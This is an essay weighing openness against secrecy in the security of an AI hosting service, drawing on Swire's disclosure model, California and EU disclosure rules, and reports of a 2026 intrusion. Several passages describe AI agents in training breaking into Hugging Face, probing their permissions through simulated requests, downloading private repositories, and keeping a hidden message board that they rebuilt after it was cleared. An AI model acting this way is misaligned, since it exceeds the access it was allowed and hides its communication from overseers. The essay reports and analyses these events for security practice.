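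A commitment is the weakest technical evidence in the table but may be the easiest to enforce. If Tarn promises in its contract to delete prompts and then keeps them, the law firm can sue. A diagram of the adapter store usually contains no promise that the firm could enforce.

The provider also chooses what to release. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information about AI systems rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Suppose Tarn has a serious flaw and hires four teams, each with a 40% chance of finding it. If the teams work independently, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.4⁴) that at least one finds nothing, and Tarn can then publish only that team's report without saying anything false. Announcing each test before it starts would let readers notice the missing reports.

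### Kerckhoffs, open design and Swire's model

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Armies lose equipment, and they can replace a key much faster than a whole cipher system. Saltzer and Schroeder brought the idea to computing in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides, states their principle of open design as "The design should not be secret." Engineers who follow it rely on keys and passwords for protection, so outsiders can review the design without endangering the system.

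Under either principle, Tarn should build a service that would stay secure even if outsiders knew how it worked. Neither principle requires Tarn to publish those details, and keeping them private may make even a well-built service slightly harder to attack.

The law professor Peter Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to work out when that extra secrecy is worth having. He started from two slogans that experts repeat with equal confidence, "there is no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships". The slogans rest on different assumptions about how much publishing information helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Open-source programmers expect many reviewers to improve published code and attackers to learn little they couldn't find out anyway. A navy expects that publishing a convoy's route would tell the enemy a great deal and wouldn't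 lead outsiders to improve the route.

Swire then rates several factors as high or low. A hidden defence is worth more if it works well against a first attack and defenders can change it before the next one. It is worth less if attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls the model "semi-mathematical" because it has no numbers, and singles out surveillance as a case where secrecy greatly helps the watcher. An internet login page is close to the opposite case, since anyone can test it thousands of times and see each response.

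In Swire's view, computer security differs from physical security only in how these factors usually apply. The security researcher Dave Aitel called this "simply wrong" and asked, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" Copying a file leaves the original in place, so it is harder to notice than the theft of a chair. This is a good objection to treating the two kinds of security alike, but it also fits into the model, because Tarn can't change a hidden defence in time if it doesn't know that somebody has discovered it.

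### Four premises for openness

The argument for publishing configuration files is that the files match what runs in production, competent people read them, defenders gain more from them than attackers do, and the provider fixes the problems readers report.

The first premise can fail without anyone noticing, as it did at Fell, where an engineer changed the live cluster but the files stayed identical to Tarn's. A mismatch between the files and the live system hurts honest readers more than attackers, because honest readers need permission to test a route they find in the files. Without testing it, they may report a fault that isn't there or trust a protection that someone has switched off.

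Publishing a system's design lets many people review it but doesn't ensure that anyone will. Nanos and colleagues report that Google's Chrome team recently described a flaw that had been in the code for 13 years and let attackers escape the browser's sandbox. Most of Chrome's code is public, and the browser attracts far more expert attention than Tarn's role files would. Tarn could encourage review by paying for reports of flaws, or a large customer could assign someone to read the files before signing a contract.

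Whether defenders gain more depends on who finds a fault first. Suppose Tarn's files contain one exploitable fault. Let a be the average rate per month at which attackers would find it, h the rate for honest reviewers, and d the number of months Tarn needs to repair a reported fault. If discoveries come at random times, Tarn escapes only if an honest reviewer finds the fault first, with probability h/(a + h), and no attacker then finds it during the repair, with probability e^(−ad). The chance R that an attacker finds it in time is therefore

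R = 1 − [h / (a + h)] e^(−ad).

With invented rates, the formula gives:

| Situation | a | h | d | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private files | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 34% |
| Published files with many honest readers | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1 | 22% |
| Published files with no additional honest readers | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1 | 61% |
| Private files, slow repairs | 0.01 | 0.02 | 12 | 41% |
| Published files with many honest readers, slow repairs | 0.03 | 0.12 | 12 | 44% |

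In the second row, publishing makes Tarn safer because it increases honest discoveries sixfold and hostile ones only threefold. If only attackers read the files, the risk nearly doubles. The formula leaves out timing, which favours secrecy somewhat because attacks tend to come later when the files are private, and Tarn may have replaced the faulty program by then.

The last row fails because it assumes that providers repair what people report. SemiAnalysis's experience with GPU clouds was mixed. The providers eventually corrected the faults its testers reported, but the one whose shared control plane let one tenant run code as another needed detailed instructions and repeated reminders over a few months. The main repair was an upgrade to a current version of its software. Publishing the files of a company that slow would mostly help attackers.

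### Three premises for secrecy

Keeping the files private protects Tarn if attackers don't already have the information, if it is hard for them to get, and if it stays secret.

Attackers already have much of the information that publishing security practices would reveal. Tarn runs Kubernetes and vLLM, whose source code, default settings and security warnings are public. The agents that broke into Hugging Face may have read the storage driver's role from outside the cluster before using it. They could not have looked up Hugging Face's own choices, such as its use of one credential for many clusters, in the same way. Secrecy protects choices like that one, which are also the choices where an outside reviewer would have been most useful.

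The agents could discover what they were allowed to do by trying it. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira explains that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud company in a mode that only simulates the action. They could learn from the reply without breaking anything. In Swire's terms, they made many attempts and learned from each.

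The agents also shared what they learned. Nanos and colleagues summarize OpenAI's account of the preceding months, when agents in training used a package server inside OpenAI as a message board. One agent left a file there on May 8, and another found it four days later. The accumulated notes were already there when another model began training in June. OpenAI cleared the board on July 4, but by July 8 the agents had rebuilt it, using folder names as messages. Obscurity offers little protection against attackers who can share discoveries this easily.

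If Tarn's files are private, an intruder has to make more failed attempts, and each one may trigger an alert. This helps the defender only if somebody responds to the alerts in time.

The third premise is the hardest to guarantee. Employees leave, contractors keep copies, and intruders steal files. OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, which ended any protection that depended on keeping that code secret. Kerckhoffs's argument applies to cloud services because a company can replace stolen passwords the same day but needs months to redesign a cluster.

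Some effective defences depend on secrecy. SANS, which trains security professionals, recommends setting up fake credentials, package registries and clusters, because AI agents can't easily distinguish them from real ones. An agent that uses a fake key loses time and gives the defender a reliable alert. Publishing which keys are fake would make them useless. Tarn can also replace decoys within minutes of an intruder discovering them, whereas the main argument against relying on a hidden architecture is that it can't be replaced quickly.

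### Whether AI changes the balance

If AI can find flaws and build attacks faster, secrecy might look more attractive, since attackers could turn anything Tarn publishes into an attack within hours. Nanos and colleagues expected to see AI's effect in the CVE catalogue but mostly didn't. They found no clear rise in quarterly entries for NVIDIA's GPU driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes or Docker. For the Linux kernel, August 2026 was on course for the highest monthly count since the kernel's developers began issuing their own CVE numbers, but June's count was close to the long-term median.

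The same article contains evidence on the other side. Organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding flaws in widely used software, had a statistically significant rise in CVEs compared with similar organizations outside it. But members may have wanted to publicize their results, and Nanos and colleagues acknowledge running many tests that showed nothing, so one positive result is weaker evidence. CVEs in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software also rose sharply, which Nanos and colleagues attribute mainly to growing use and frequent changes. Chrome's developers report a steep increase in fixes since they began using agents to find and repair flaws.

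Counts may also lag behind discoveries, because assigning and publishing a CVE takes at least a week, and longer when reviewers are overwhelmed. More importantly, a count of CVEs doesn't measure how quickly attackers use a flaw. The number of new entries could stay the same while the time from publication to attack fell from months to hours. Misconfigurations like those at Hugging Face don't get CVEs. The flat counts are reasonable evidence against a surge in newly catalogued flaws by mid-2026, but they are of little help in deciding whether Tarn should publish its role files.

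The race between attackers and honest reviewers better shows what AI might change. Suppose AI helps both sides find faults ten times as fast, while Tarn still takes a month to repair them. The chance that an attacker finds the fault in time rises from 34% to 40% with private files, and from 22% to 41% with published files and many honest readers, so publishing no longer has an advantage. If Tarn also repairs faults ten times as fast, in about three days, the chances return to 34% and 22%. Faster discovery is therefore more a reason to speed up repairs before publishing anything sensitive than to keep files secret.

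AI may not help attackers and defenders equally, though. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack material, so its staff used an open-weight model instead. SemiAnalysis's testers had similar trouble reproducing known flaws for the providers they were helping. They wrote most of the code by hand or with open-weight models, one of which sometimes produced demonstrations that didn't work. Commercial models would refuse a criminal's requests too, but their filters can slow an honest reader of Tarn's files more than an attacker who already has an unrestricted model.

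AI also shortens the time a flaw stays secret. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, considers flaws found with AI "pretty much by definition not secret", because others can run the same model on the same code. NVIDIA gives members of its embargo program early notice of flaws so that they can prepare fixes. Nanos and colleagues recommend that GPU clouds join, but also report the view that AI makes such programs irrelevant. A few days' notice would still help an operator with thousands of machines, as long as the operator doesn't assume that attackers will wait for the announcement.

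### Designs, live secrets and unrepaired flaws

Debates about openness often go wrong because one side assumes the other wants to publish everything. In a letter that Farber (2004) circulated as *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, David Byrden complained that Swire's paper made this mistake, and wrote that advocates of disclosure don't recommend revealing every detail. Almost nobody wants Tarn to publish its database password, the law firm's adapter or the details of a flaw it hasn't fixed.

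Tarn can publish a manifest that names a secret without including its value. Publishing the repository's full history is riskier, because a password that an engineer deleted last year may still be in an earlier version. Tarn would have to replace every password that ever appeared in the repository before publishing the history.

Tarn should wait to describe a flaw until it has installed the repair, and a researcher can set a deadline for publishing in case Tarn does nothing. There is a case for warning customers sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, but they can be told what to switch off without an explanation of how the attack works.

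Whether to publish exact version numbers is less clear. Customers could use them to check whether Tarn patches promptly, but attackers could use them to choose a known flaw. Publishing the numbers does little harm if Tarn installs patches within a day. If it patches once a quarter, the list would help attackers for most of the year, but the law firm would also have good reason to want to know about the delay.

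Companies also keep secrets for competitive reasons, which Swire distinguishes from security reasons in a follow-up paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. Tarn might hide its scheduling method so that rivals can't copy it. That is a legitimate reason, but the law firm should ask which attack the secrecy prevents before accepting "security" as the explanation.

### What leading AI companies publish

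Leading developers mostly publish commitments and general descriptions of controls for protecting model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reports that every developer whose policy it studied promised to secure its more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, notes that developers often redact the safety and security protocols they publish.

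The more detailed disclosures tend to concern one product or one failure. Apple publishes the software images for Private Cloud Compute, which is much stronger evidence than a promise but covers only that service. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" one of the models involved, a prototype it had never meant to release. Outsiders can't tell from this who holds the decryption key or how many people could reactivate the model. None of these documents would let a customer work out who can access a fine-tuned model on an ordinary commercial service.

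Readers of a redacted document can't judge whether the missing parts matter. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that companies publish a redaction policy that allows them to remove only important intellectual property and very dangerous information. Independent reviewers would read the unredacted report, then comment publicly on whether the company had followed its policy and whether the redactions hid key evidence of risk. The proposal concerns reports on catastrophic risk, but it would suit a security report equally well. A reviewer could confirm that Tarn had removed its machines' addresses but kept the paragraph about its failed isolation test.

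### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, makes some of this publication compulsory. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. In the EU, a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains its security chapter.

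| | California's SB 53 | EU code, security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish or report | Developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had annual revenue above $500 million | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones |
| What it covers | How the developer secures unreleased weights | Protection of models and their physical infrastructure against theft and unauthorized access |
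| What the public gets | A safety framework, with redactions | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What developers may remove | Trade secrets, and details whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken the protections |
| Must they explain removals? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and they must keep the original for five years | The chapter sets no such duty for the summary |
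| What the government gets | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | A full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them |

California requires a developer to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", which it could do without mentioning customers' prompts, fine-tuning files or the separation between tenants. The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This makes a published commitment riskier to break, but a developer can still word the commitment vaguely.

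ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with the law and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law more favourably. It says the law lets developers design their own protections and gives government the power to verify their claims, but it also calls for California to strengthen its system of outside assessment. ARI's description is closer to the law's text, which requires no outside audit.

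The public will learn little from incident reports under SB 53. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. The office will publish anonymized totals once a year, starting in 2027. Developers don't have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless it leads to further harm, such as death or injury. Signatories to the EU code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights, to the EU's AI Office.

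The AI Office also sees much more than Californian officials do. Signatories must describe all their security measures to it, explain how these would stop the attackers they expect, and attach any available reports from outside security reviews. The public may get only a summary, so it has to trust the regulator to read the full report carefully.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Meta is not listed, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission can enforce the underlying rules from August 2, 2026, for example by demanding information or access to a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

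Neither text would require Tarn to publish anything. Tarn itself has used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations for training. The EU code's security commitment exempts any model weaker than a publicly downloadable one, and it ends for other models once their weights are public. These limits make sense if the danger is that a thief could gain a powerful model, but they mean the commitment does not protect the law firm, whose adapter matters because it is private.

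The rules may change soon. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after its own models attacked Hugging Face. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two newer California laws. One creates state-approved auditors whom developers may choose to hire, and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. In September 2026, the governor also ordered recommendations on mandatory verification. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers similar laws in New York and Illinois. A draft federal bill described in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) would override state laws on model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it.

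### A detailed post-mortem and an anonymous survey

Hugging Face published its first notice on July 16, 2026, three days after the intrusion ended, while it was still working out whether the intruders had reached customers' data. On July 27, Hugging Face published the full timeline, which was 23 printed pages long. OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post the next day.

Each company's report helped fill gaps in the other's. Hugging Face had mentioned a package server at OpenAI without naming the product. OpenAI identified it as JFrog's Artifactory and disclosed that its models had also broken into accounts on four public services. Hugging Face later corrected its post to say that the hosting company Modal had not been hacked, because the agents had used a program that one of Modal's customers had left open. breached.company, a small security site, counts four reports on the incident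 by late August, including one by METR and Redwood Research, whose staff worked on site and took no payment. The site says the reports support each other on the forensic evidence, although OpenAI and Hugging Face still differ on some times and on what the agents read.

Even a candid report is limited by the records behind it. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't mean nothing left the system. To judge such a finding, a reader needs to know which logs the company had, how far back they went, and whether the intruder could have altered them.

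Defenders quickly put the timeline to use. Elastic matched each stage of the attack to rules that its customers could switch on, and Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* recommends the report to security teams at companies that have nothing to do with AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it a "crash-course in modern adversarial security approaches", and attackers can learn from it too. But Hugging Face had already repaired its entry points, and the attack route was not new. The new information was mostly about which ordinary mistakes had combined and which protections had held. That helps people who run clusters more than it helps attackers who can already break into them.

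SemiAnalysis, by contrast, described the faults it found in its survey of GPU clouds in detail, but did not name the providers responsible for the serious ones or say why. Its testers had confirmed the repairs, or received written confirmation of them, before publication, so the need to protect unrepaired systems can explain little of this decision. One possible reason is that a provider with a badly designed network may have other faults, and naming it could attract attackers. Another is that SemiAnalysis depends on providers to lend it clusters, and some might refuse if the tests could bring them bad publicity.

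Operators can learn almost as much from findings that don't name the providers. Anyone who runs InfiniBand can check for an active default partition without knowing which provider left one in place. Customers lose far more from anonymity because they can't tell which providers had the failures. If five of the 25 providers had serious failures, a reader with no other information would give every provider a 20% chance of being one of the five, including the 20 careful ones. SemiAnalysis could name each provider some months after the repair and publish the provider's response alongside, which would give customers something to act on and providers a reason to repair quickly.

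Hugging Face's openness puts it at a disadvantage to the unnamed providers. Anyone comparing hosting companies can now read 23 pages about its mistakes and nothing about those of a competitor that published no report. The competitor may have had no intrusion, failed to notice one, or kept one quiet. If the law firm rejects every provider that has described a breach, the providers left may include some that missed or concealed one.
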